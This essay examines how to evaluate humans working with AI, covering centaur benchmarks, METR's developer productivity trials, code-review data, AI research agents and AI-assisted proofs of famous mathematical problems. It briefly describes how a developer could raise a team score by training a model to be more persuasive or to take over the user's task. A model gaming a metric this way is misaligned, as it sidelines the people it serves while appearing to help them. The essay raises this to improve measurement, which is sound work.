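Haupt and Brynjolfsson argue that centaur evaluations would measure qualities such as helpfulness and interpretability directly, and could be harder and more realistic than existing tests. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where both work, adds that strong models soon get top scores on exam-style benchmarks, which then no longer distinguish between them.

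The lab's version of a centaur evaluation specifies who takes part and what training they may have, what the person and the model can each see and do, and how the result is scored, including limits on time and tokens. Researchers may also keep transcripts to find out why teams fail. They would report the three scores, the differences between them, and the gains from extra human time and extra computing. An organisation can use those gains to decide where to spend its next dollar. If another dollar of someone's time adds half a point and another dollar of computing adds a fifth of a point, the organisation should spend the dollar on the person's time.

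Kulveit and colleagues share much of this argument but put more weight on the abilities that solo tests neglect, such as asking clarifying questions, admitting uncertainty and helping people learn. They also point out that tests of whether AI helps people build weapons are already team tests, and that testing the AI alone would greatly underestimate the danger. They propose measuring much more than the task score.

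| Dimension | Metrics |
| --- | --- |
| Team task performance | Outcome quality, efficiency, robustness, innovation |
| Human-centric outcomes | Satisfaction, skill enhancement, cognitive load, trust calibration, agency |
| Collaborative fluency | Interaction efficiency, shared awareness, adaptability, error resilience |

They would weight these differently for different kinds of work. When the AI recommends and a person decides, they would prioritize how well people know when to override the AI. When a person supervises an AI that makes the decisions, they would look at how many errors the person catches and whether the person stays attentive.

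The two papers make a claim about measurement and a claim about incentives. The Oxford trial and ChatBench strongly support the measurement claim, since both found large differences between models alone and models with users. The incentive claim is that benchmarks steer developers, so team benchmarks would steer them away from replacing workers. Developers plausibly pursue published scores, but neither study tests whether a different score would lead to different products, let alone different effects on jobs.

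A team score could reward a model for replacing its user. The GPT-4o users in ChatBench would have scored higher in maths and physics if they had typed in the whole question and copied the answer. A developer could therefore raise the team score by training the model to be more persuasive or to take over the task as soon as possible, even though the person would then add nothing. Publishing the marginal human contribution next to the team score would reveal this, as would the metrics for skill and agency, but a leaderboard with a single ranking would hide it.

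Progress has been slow. In 2026, more than a year after Haupt and Brynjolfsson's paper, the Stanford lab still described its centaur evaluations as "currently being prepared". So researchers could use the project's framework, but its benchmark was not yet finished.

### What a test costs

Human participants are slower and more expensive than a file of questions, as both papers admit. The size of the bill depends mainly on how small a difference the test must detect. For two groups with true success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of independent answers needed in each is approximately

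n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Distinguishing 70% accuracy from 75% takes about 1,250 answers per group, and distinguishing 70% from 72% takes about 8,100. Sample size matters particularly for strong models, because a team with a 95% accurate AI may be able to improve on it by only one percentage point, and distinguishing 95% from 96% takes about 6,700 answers per group.

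Answers from the same person aren't independent, because some people generally do better than others. If each person answers m questions and the correlation between their answers is ρ, the number of answers needed is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)·ρ. With nine questions per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.8, so a study that would need 1,250 independent answers needs 2,250 answers from 250 people.

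ChatBench paid people at most $6.30 for about 25 minutes, so testing 250 people at that rate would cost less than $1,600 before fees. Hiring 250 specialists at $150 an hour for the same time would cost about $15,600. Cost is therefore a weak objection to testing chatbots on short tasks with the general public, at least for a company that trains large models, but a stronger one when the work takes experts days. Both kinds of test also involve delay, because researchers have to get ethical approval and recruit people before they get any results.

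Two methods reduce the number of human answers a study needs. The first is to have the AI answer each question many times, which can be done cheaply and makes its score nearly exact. Distinguishing a team score of 75% from a known AI score of 70% then takes about 640 independent team answers, instead of 1,250 in each of two groups. The second is to have the same person answer with and without the AI, which removes much of the variation between people. This method may slightly change what the study measures. In ChatBench, answering without the AI first made no difference to the average team score with GPT-4o but raised it by about 3 points with Llama.

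Usage logs are a cheaper source of evidence, and Kulveit and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports on the longest tasks people complete with its models. But users choose which tasks to bring to a model, and logs don't show how well they would have done without it.

### Different people and older models

Variation between people makes results harder to reproduce. Two laboratories could test the same model and get different team scores because one recruited students and the other recruited nurses. Larger samples don't solve this, since they only give a more precise estimate for the group each laboratory recruited. Kulveit and colleagues recommend describing the participants fully and comparing each person with themselves. They consider skill at working with AI especially important to measure, and the work of Riedl and Weidmann suggests that this skill can be measured.

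Results also vary with the interface. Kulveit and colleagues describe a study by Chen and Chan (2024) in which a language model either wrote the main content or commented on what people had written. The model's comments brought non-experts closer to the quality of experts, but having it write the content made experts' work worse. A test of one interface therefore can't represent every product built on the same model.

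Results also date quickly. By 2026 the models in the Oxford trial and ChatBench were several generations old, so their exact scores are poor guides to current systems, which may be better at asking for missing facts. There is still reason to doubt that a model's solo scores predict its users' results, because even a more accurate model needs relevant facts from its user. Only new trials can establish how much worse current models perform in conversation with users than alone.

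Repeating the same test with each new model would help, but users change too. If people score 5 points higher with this year's model than with last year's, the gain may come only from another year of practice with chatbots. The laboratory can check by giving some of the new participants the old model. Companies withdraw old models, so the one used for comparison should be a model whose weights anyone can download and keep, such as a Llama model.

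### Simulated users

A language model that plays the user would avoid most of these costs. Chang and colleagues built one by giving GPT-4o a question and asking it to write the messages a person would send, then submit an answer. They trained a second version on the real conversations from 237 of their questions and tested both versions on the other 159. The figures are correlations with real users' accuracy on each question.

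| Predictor of real users' accuracy | With GPT-4o | With Llama |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone, free text | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Untrained simulated user | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user trained on real conversations | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Without training, the simulated user predicted real users less well than the model's solo score did. It rarely made the mistakes people make, and so greatly overestimated how well they would do. Training helped, but with Llama the improvement over the solo score was small (0.65 against 0.61). The trained version's average error per question was still 15 to 17 percentage points.

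It was also trained on conversations with the two models it was tested on. A new model that asks more questions or gives longer answers would put its users in situations that the training data don't contain. The Oxford researchers also tried simulated patients and found that they did not predict the failures of real participants.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that simulated users probably understate people's biases, tiredness, emotion and variety. They would use simulated users for quick screening and early design work, and real participants for important decisions. That division is reasonable if developers regularly check the simulation against real people, because a simulation that makes too few mistakes would be most misleading about the failures a team test is meant to find.

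### A sound design

Kulveit and colleagues propose using real issues from open-source software projects as a first benchmark. Participants would work alone, work with an AI in real time, or hand tasks to it and return later. The AI would also work alone. The same design suits a test of a chatbot on shorter tasks, with some groups added to keep the comparisons fair.

| Group | Conditions | Purpose |
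| --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | Their usual tools except the AI, with a fixed time limit | Gives H |
| AI alone | The complete question and as much computing as the team uses | Gives A |
| AI alone with more computing | The same, plus computing worth the person's pay | Tests whether the person is worth the cost |
| Team, new users | The AI, the usual tools and the same time limit | Gives T for people who have just started |
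| Team, trained users | The same after practice with feedback | Gives T for people who know the system |

Researchers should assign people to groups at random and publish their analysis plan in advance, as Chang and colleagues did. Each question should appear in every group, so that no group gets easier questions. If the task depends on facts that only the user has, researchers should state who wrote the complete description for the AI-alone groups. They shouldn't present the AI-alone score as the performance of a service people could buy.

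Experiments should include a separate group of trained users, because Berger and colleagues found that the typical experiment offered neither practice nor feedback. But practice can also teach people the subject, and that improvement would look like a benefit of the AI. The people who work alone should therefore get equal practice on similar questions, with their own tools and the same feedback. New users should still be tested when a product is for the general public, most of whom will start without any training.

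Researchers should score each conversation as well as the final answer, recording whether the model ever gave the right answer and whether the user adopted it. They can also send a user's opening message to fresh copies of the model many times. If the copies usually fail, the message probably left something out. If they usually succeed, the user got an unusually bad reply or the conversation went wrong later. Developers can make the model ask for missing facts, or make its replies shorter or clearer if users overlook the right answer among several suggestions.

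## Software and AI research: teams over hours and weeks

A ChatBench user needed one answer from a short conversation. A programmer who works with an AI all afternoon can keep the parts of the task she does best and give the AI the rest. She can look at a half-finished program and redirect the AI before it wastes more time. But she also has to explain the work to the AI, then read and fix what it produces.

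A simple model shows when this pays. Suppose a person would need t minutes to do a task alone. With the AI, they spend b minutes on instructions and v minutes on checking. The result is usable with probability p, and otherwise they do the task themselves. Ignoring time spent waiting, the AI saves time on average if

b + v < p·t

If instructions and checking take 45 minutes, a newcomer who would need two hours alone saves time on average if the AI succeeds more than 37.5% of the time. An expert who would need only 50 minutes saves time only if it succeeds more than 90% of the time. So the same AI can speed up a newcomer and slow down an expert. Looking at partial results helps because the person can drop a bad attempt before spending the full checking time on it.

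Feedback doesn't always fix a bad attempt. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a writer at the research institute who asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article from supplied data. After giving it two rounds of feedback, about forty comments in all, the writer still preferred to start from scratch. This is one person's judgment of one article, but in this case reviewing the draft took more effort than it saved.

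Most studies of longer work measure augmentation, in speed or output, and few also report what the AI would have done alone.

### METR's 2025 trial

The best-known experiment comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers completed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed their tasks in advance, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

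Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts in economics had predicted a 39% saving, and those in machine learning 38%.

The developers could ignore the AI even when they were allowed to use it. If they had always known when it would help, access to it could hardly have slowed them down, so they probably used it on tasks where it didn't help. The condition above is also hardest to meet for developers like these, who knew their code well and could work quickly alone.

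The trial's measurement of AI tools is now mainly of historical interest. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that later models might speed up the same developers on the same kind of work. The trial's finding about self-reports remains more relevant, because many later estimates depend on asking people how much time they saved.

### The tasks that developers withheld

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In its February 2026 update, METR (2026) reported data on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

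METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers it surveyed had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. Other developers declined to join the trial.

For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four, which cuts the total from 20 hours to 14.6, a saving of 27%. If the developer withholds three of the four tasks on which AI helps most, the trial would measure a cut from 14 hours to 12.2, a saving of 13%. Random assignment can't correct this bias, because it applies only to the tasks the developer submits. Recruiting more developers with the same habit would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the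 bias.

Unfinished work could add to the bias. Some developers were less likely to complete a task when they couldn't use AI, and one completed none of those tasks. If they abandoned the slowest ones, the recorded times would make unaided work look faster than it was. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

The size of the bias is uncertain. METR thinks the selection affects a minority of developers and tasks. Withholding tasks also hides a benefit only if developers can tell where AI will help, and in the first trial they were badly wrong about this on average. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, found some sign that they can. The speedup was 6% overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The withheld tasks may well have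 shown even larger gains.

The comparison between the two trials is also poor evidence of how much the tools improved. METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to do tedious work by hand. Some task selection had also already occurred in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, as well as large open-ended ones.

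METR has considered running shorter experiments, paying developers more, fixing the tasks in advance, and assigning each developer to use AI on all tasks or none. The last design would stop developers from choosing tasks strategically, but it would increase the selection bias in who agrees to take part even more.

### Time saved and value added

METR has since relied partly on surveys. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026 and published the results in May. The median respondent said that AI made their work 3 times as fast. The median answers to three questions about the value of their work were lower, from 1.4 to 2 times.

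AI can speed up work more than it raises the work's value, because people do different work when they have AI. Suppose a programmer finishes her usual 40 hours of work in 30 hours with AI. She spends the other ten on dashboards that would have taken 100 hours without AI, but are worth only five hours of her usual work. In 40 hours she has done what would have taken 140, a speedup of 3.5 times, but the value of her work has risen by only about 13%.

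The same problem affects estimates from logs and code. In another note from February, METR (2026) estimated time savings of 1.5 to 13 times on tasks that seven of its technical staff did with Claude Code, and called this a soft upper bound on the true benefit. Epoch AI gave a similar warning about its study of the code behind OpenAI's Codex, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different.

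There are reasons to discount even the survey's value figures. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven people who claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more value questions. It could inspect public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

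### Counting output

Company records don't depend on people's memories, but the things they count may not be important. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a target of doubling output with AI. The measure was pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes that colleagues can review before adding them to the main code. The monthly number per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, which is 2.09 times as many.

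Some of that increase would have happened anyway. When He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and removed each month's company-wide changes, the gain was 1.46 times at April 2026 levels of AI use. Two other methods gave average gains after adoption of only about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

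Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. But the count missed a large change in who checked the code:

- The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%.
- The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.
- The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

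The total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, so the number that no other person reviewed grew roughly ninefold. A growing share of the team's output was therefore closer to the work of one developer and an AI. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but that measure wouldn't detect working code that will be hard to maintain.

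Evidence on how often open-source projects review AI-assisted code is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, found that the typical review rate for AI pull requests was 8.1 percentage points lower than for others. That gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for much of it. The review rate for a group labelled "fleet operators" fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI-written pull requests.

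The apparent gain also depends on which stage of the work researchers count. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The table gives output after adopting all three generations of AI tools, as a multiple of output without them. The three generations are autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work unattended.

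| What the researchers counted | Multiple |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, while releases rose by 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do between writing code and releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace the other, and at zero neither can replace the other at all.

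An example with one stage and equal weights shows what 0.25 implies. Let X be the amount of code arriving from the AI and L the human effort that turns it into a product, both starting at 1. Output is then

Y = (½·X⁻³ + ½·L⁻³)^(−1/3)

If X rises to 2.8 and L stays at 1, output rises by 24%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%. At X = 2.8, 10% more human effort adds about 9.5% to output, while 10% more code adds about 0.4%. On these figures, a firm would gain more from people who can review and finish the work than from more code, unless AI can take over the reviewing and finishing too.

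The pattern may have explanations other than a human bottleneck. When code is easy to produce, developers may write things that were never worth releasing. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces and found more new apps overall, but no rise in total use during the apps' first three months. They can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or users hadn't found them yet. Their data also leave out most software that companies build for internal use.

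### Agents that did the engineering

Research also requires someone to decide which results are worth having. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other concerned how to detect when a model that works on tables is given unfamiliar data. For each question, the agent had $3,000 of model use, additional computing for experiments and six days, including a one-day extension. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

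The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. The people running the study fixed one software bug and asked for a more readable rewrite, but otherwise left the research to the agents. The authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The authors thought the agents' opening ideas were reasonable and close to their own, but the agents dropped good ideas after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats in response instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

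The result doesn't seem limited to one model. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested on one of the questions with different software, also failed to make a novel contribution. It mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days.

Two questions are a small sample, though, and the graders had already chosen their own approaches and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway process. Bias alone probably doesn't explain the low scores, since both papers also broke the conference's length limit. But the study doesn't show how much of AI research requires this kind of judgment and how much consists of improving a known measure, which agents do much better.

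It also has no team score. The failures suggest where a person might add most, for example by telling the agent after five hours to go back and test its other ideas properly. That could help a lot and take very little human time, or each correction could lead to another problem, as with Epoch's article. Researchers could test this by giving a second set of agents the same budget plus an hour a day with an expert, and having other experts grade the work from both sets without knowing which was which.

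### Losing the unaided baseline

METR's developers were reluctant to work without AI. *Cyborg evals*, a proposal for a new kind of test, argues that many can no longer work as fast without it as they once did. It compares these developers to modern steel, which carries traces of radioactivity from atomic bomb tests, so makers of sensitive instruments have had to salvage steel from old ships.

In its illustration, a task takes an unaided engineer 8 hours in 2024 and 20 hours in 2026. If a team needs 5 hours in both years, augmentation grows from 3 hours saved to 15, although the team is no faster. The AI's rating can also rise, because METR's time horizons measure an AI's ability by how long the tasks it can complete take skilled humans. The same task would count as 20 hours long instead of 8.

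The figures of 8 and 20 are invented, and METR's survey shows unwillingness rather than lost skill. The endoscopists who found fewer growths after their clinics introduced AI may have lost skill, but this is disputed. Either problem is enough to spoil the baseline. Even engineers who can still work unaided provide no data if they refuse to take part.

Engineers who have never used AI are rare and increasingly unlike the rest of the profession, so they make a poor comparison group. Demirer and colleagues instead matched each AI user with a similar developer from the same week one year earlier, because developers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately. A study by He and colleagues compared each developer with their own past. Both methods depend on records from before people adopted AI, and those records will become less useful as projects, tools and the workforce change.

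### Comparing one model generation with the next

*Cyborg evals* proposes dropping the unaided group. Researchers would instead compare the scores of people working with the current generation of models and people working with the next. They would also test each model alone and track A/T, the model's score as a share of the team's. When this share reaches 100%, the person no longer adds anything on that test.

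These invented scores show what the two measures could reveal.

| Model generation | AI alone (A) | Team (T) | Team's gain over the last generation | AI's share (A/T) | Marginal human contribution (T − A) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 70 | | 57% | 30 |
| 2 | 60 | 80 | +10 | 75% | 20 |
| 3 | 78 | 84 | +4 | 93% | 6 |

The AI alone improves by 20 points and then by 18. The team improves by 10 and then by only 4, because much of what the new models can do is work people were already doing. A firm that will keep its engineers should expect the team's smaller gains. The last two columns are more useful for judging when the engineers will no longer be needed.

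The design doesn't require anyone to give up AI altogether, so developers should withhold fewer tasks, at least while the older model is still tolerable. Random assignment would also let researchers separate the effect of a better model from the effect of practice. He and colleagues couldn't do this because new models arrived at their company while people were using AI more and more.

Measuring synergy also doesn't require the unaided score when the AI is clearly better than a person alone, because synergy then equals T − A. If the person might still be better, a cyborg evaluation can't establish synergy.

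The design can't measure the total benefit of having AI, even if the gains between generations are added up. If one study finds that model 2 adds 10 points over model 1, and next year's finds that model 3 adds 4 points over model 2, the total gain is 14 points only if people would do equally well with model 2 in both years. They may have become better at using it or worse at everything else. Participants will also usually know the old model better than the new one, so a study should give them time to practise with both.

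The share A/T needs care too, because it depends on how many easy tasks the test contains. Suppose the first generation's scores are out of 100 tasks, and researchers add another 100 that the AI and the team both always complete. The share rises from 57% to 82%, though the person still adds the same 30 tasks. The share can also exceed 100%, as it would on the hotel reviews, where the AI scored 73 and the team 69. *Cyborg evals* recommends tasks that are easy for a person and an AI together but hard for the AI alone. Such tasks leave room to measure progress but make people look more necessary than they are in software work generally.

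Forecasting full automation from a rising share is even riskier. The last few percentage points may take much longer than the trend suggests, and a share of 100% would apply only to the tasks tested. In the Kirgis study, for example, a person chose the research question before the agent began.

The proposal's example shows how hard the comparison is without a controlled test. Anthropic had a group of Opus 4.6 agents build a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, with little human involvement. Paul Biggar, who has a doctorate in compiler design, built another in one to two weeks with Claude Code and estimated that it would have taken him at least two years unaided. *Cyborg evals* plots the costs together as a sign of synergy. But the compilers were for different languages, the two-year figure is only Biggar's estimate, and an engineer had built custom software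 to run the "AI alone" project.

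## Mathematics: what the mathematician adds

A mathematical proof is easier to grade than a program or a research paper, because it is either valid or not, and a computer can often check which. In 2026, AI companies and mathematicians using AI announced proofs of several famous open problems. It is much harder to tell how much the people contributed.

We can divide the work into five jobs: choosing a problem, proposing a strategy, proving the steps, checking them and explaining the result. Someone who does little of one job may still contribute a great deal to another. Suppose a problem has 1,000 plausible strategies, only one works, and each costs $10,000 in computing to try. An AI that tries them in random order will spend about $5 million on average. A mathematician who proves none of the steps but narrows the list to 20, with the right strategy still on it, cuts that average to about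 $105,000.

The advice is worth less as computing gets cheaper. If the price falls by a factor of 50, the AI can search the full list for about $100,000, and the advice saves about $98,000 instead of $4.9 million. Something similar happened in chess, where faster engines began to find lines that people once had to supply.

### Models working with little help

On 20 May, according to Understanding AI, OpenAI announced that a language model had for the first time resolved a fairly famous problem, Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Erdős conjectured that among n points in a plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. The model found a counterexample, a way to arrange ever larger sets of points with more such pairs than he had thought possible.

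OpenAI credits the model with solving a problem that Erdős had posed decades earlier. Mathematicians then wrote an exposition, and about a week later people had reportedly reused the technique. The credit for the discovery rests on the company's word, but reuse by others is good evidence that people understood the idea.

In August, Claude tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis and failed, but found a related result on the way. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, have real part ½, except for a well-understood family. If he was right, the number of primes below any limit stays very close to its predicted value. Claude's result concerned the share of zeros that provably have real part ½.

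Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and used 60 copies of itself to check its approaches, while the people involved did little more than encourage it. The resulting paper, Claude (2026), describes a larger human role. It lists the model as author and credits it with the argument and its verification, but states that Jarred Sumner posed the problem and "guided the investigation". According to Anthropic, two of its mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, examined the work to understand the result and relate it to earlier research. Another employee worked with Claude to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

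Even encouragement may have mattered, since the research agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study dropped good ideas too early.

### Two claims about Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite within a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution, as it does for the Riemann hypothesis and the other Millennium Prize Problems.

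On 8 September, OpenAI announced that an internal model had shown that blow-up can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and produced roughly 130 billion tokens. A hundred of them began with the simpler Euler equations, which leave out friction. They succeeded after about 50 hours, which persuaded OpenAI to try the full problem. OpenAI estimated that a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort. At $150 an hour, that would buy 100,000 hours of a mathematician's time, or about 50 working years.

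OpenAI's agents still benefited from human work. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*, the company started on 1 September after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. It later traced the rumour to Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. Such a rumour is valuable because a company is more willing to spend millions on a problem that seems within reach.

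Buckmaster and Alpöge had proved blow-up for the Euler equations, building on an approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. By Buckmaster's account, they made slow progress for nearly a year, then sped up sharply from mid-August using models from several companies. He questioned whether OpenAI had followed a direction it learned from their work. OpenAI denied using the pair's data and acknowledged that the pair's result came first.

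On 20 November the pair posted a paper claiming blow-up with no outside force. Faisal writes in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (2026) that many mathematicians regard this case as the real problem.

| | OpenAI, September | Buckmaster and Alpöge, November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside force | Smooth force | None |
| Who worked on it | About 10,000 AI agents | Two mathematicians using AI throughout |
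| Length | 166 pages | 79 pages |
| Checking | OpenAI reports a full check in Lean | Key numerical calculation unpublished as of 21 November |

The November claim is stronger, but the evidence for it was incomplete when Faisal wrote. Even if the claim is correct, it won't show that a team beats an AI alone, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had two more months, could study OpenAI's proof first, and may have had access to newer models.

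OpenAI's proof also taught mathematicians little at first. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, thought the proof could help the field after serious rewriting. Both commented within about two weeks of the announcement, which is very little time for a proof of that length.

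### Alpöge, Claude and the Riemann hypothesis

On the day of the second Navier–Stokes paper, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He published the proof as Lean code with a four-page note, but no conventional paper. The evidence about who did what varies greatly between the five jobs.

| Job | Who did it | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the problem | Alpöge, who called solving it his dream after graduating in 2014 | An old interview |
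| Proposing a strategy | Alpöge at first, then increasingly Claude | Alpöge's note |
| Proving the steps | Largely Claude in the later stages | Alpöge's note |
| Checking | Volunteers running several proof checkers | Public records and repeatable checks |
| Explaining | Several mathematicians using AI, still unfinished | Published drafts |

The proof builds on Stepanov's method, which mathematicians had used to prove a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. In simplified form, the method bounds the number of points on a curve by constructing a polynomial that is zero at each point, with each zero repeated m times. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so the curve has at most d/m points, and a larger m gives a tighter bound.

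Repeated zeros have no obvious counterpart among the whole numbers. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea, which was to imitate the repeats with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. The chain's length grows like the square root of the length of a sum over primes, so a sum 100 times longer needs a chain ten times longer.

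Alpöge says his part was finding the right direction. He wanted to combine two ideas that worked in a toy setting, and guided the work to a comparable setting in the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He also admits that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics involved.

His timeline runs for about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November. As thezvi notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, it starts with a determinant that OpenAI announced on 6 October. So the effort drew on another company's AI results as well as Claude's work and Alpöge's years of preparation. The six weeks cover only the final push, not all the human time that the proof required.

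There are reasons to be careful with the note. Claude compiled the timeline, and Alpöge works for Anthropic, which makes Claude. He announced the proof the day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, though he rejects cynical readings of the timing. He wrote that a prose version had run to more than 250,000 pages, then said three days later that he had been joking. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the real length at 60,000 pages.

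None of this casts doubt on the theorem, which other people can check, but they can't check the division of labour between Alpöge and Claude in the same way. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the announcement didn't specify which version of Claude Alpöge used. The mathematician Steven Strogatz thought Alpöge had clearly played a central role in telling Claude which ideas to explore, and compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". Strogatz was interpreting the announcement, and only the full conversations could confirm his view.

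### What Lean can check

Volunteers counted about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files, with around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. Nobody has to read the code to know whether the argument is valid, because Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every step against fixed logical rules, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

On 21 November, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, declared "full confidence" in the proof. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints their statement, which gives four grounds:

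- Experts had vetted Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same raw proof file.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The checks depend on human judgment mainly at the first point. A correct proof of the wrong statement would pass the other tests, so somebody has to read the definition and confirm that it matches what mathematicians mean. This is much less work than refereeing the proof, because the definition is short and was in the library before Alpöge needed it.

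On 22 November, Lean's own checker had accepted every module, but its kernel had not yet finished checking the complete exported proof. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that by about 1 December further independent checks had succeeded and nobody had documented a serious error. The Clay Institute's rules still require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years before it considers a prize.

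The proof is narrower than some headlines suggested. Alpöge's code also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which govern primes in arithmetic progressions, but not for the broader families that mathematicians often include under that name. On 29 November, the group Axiom Math announced an extension to some of those families. Its code compiles, but it assumes three outside results, and mathematicians still have to confirm that the code states them correctly.

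### Making the proof readable

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, published a version of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. The shorter version removes 99.6% of the original code. An AI can attempt this kind of simplification without much supervision, because Lean rejects any change that breaks the proof.

The shortened proof is still code, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo is writing an account of its ideas with help from Claude and two other AI systems. He has set out the basic argument in 15 steps. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes a 265-page version that still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results. Two longer expositions, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, also relied heavily on AI, and at the start of December neither had received a complete independent review by people.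 The theorem was well checked within days, but the explanation, which can't be checked in Lean, was still a draft.

### A proof without AI

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome. Vakil says Masullo worked without AI. Masullo had spent nearly 12 years on the problem and was aiming for a broader theorem than Alpöge's, one that would cover Hecke L-functions.

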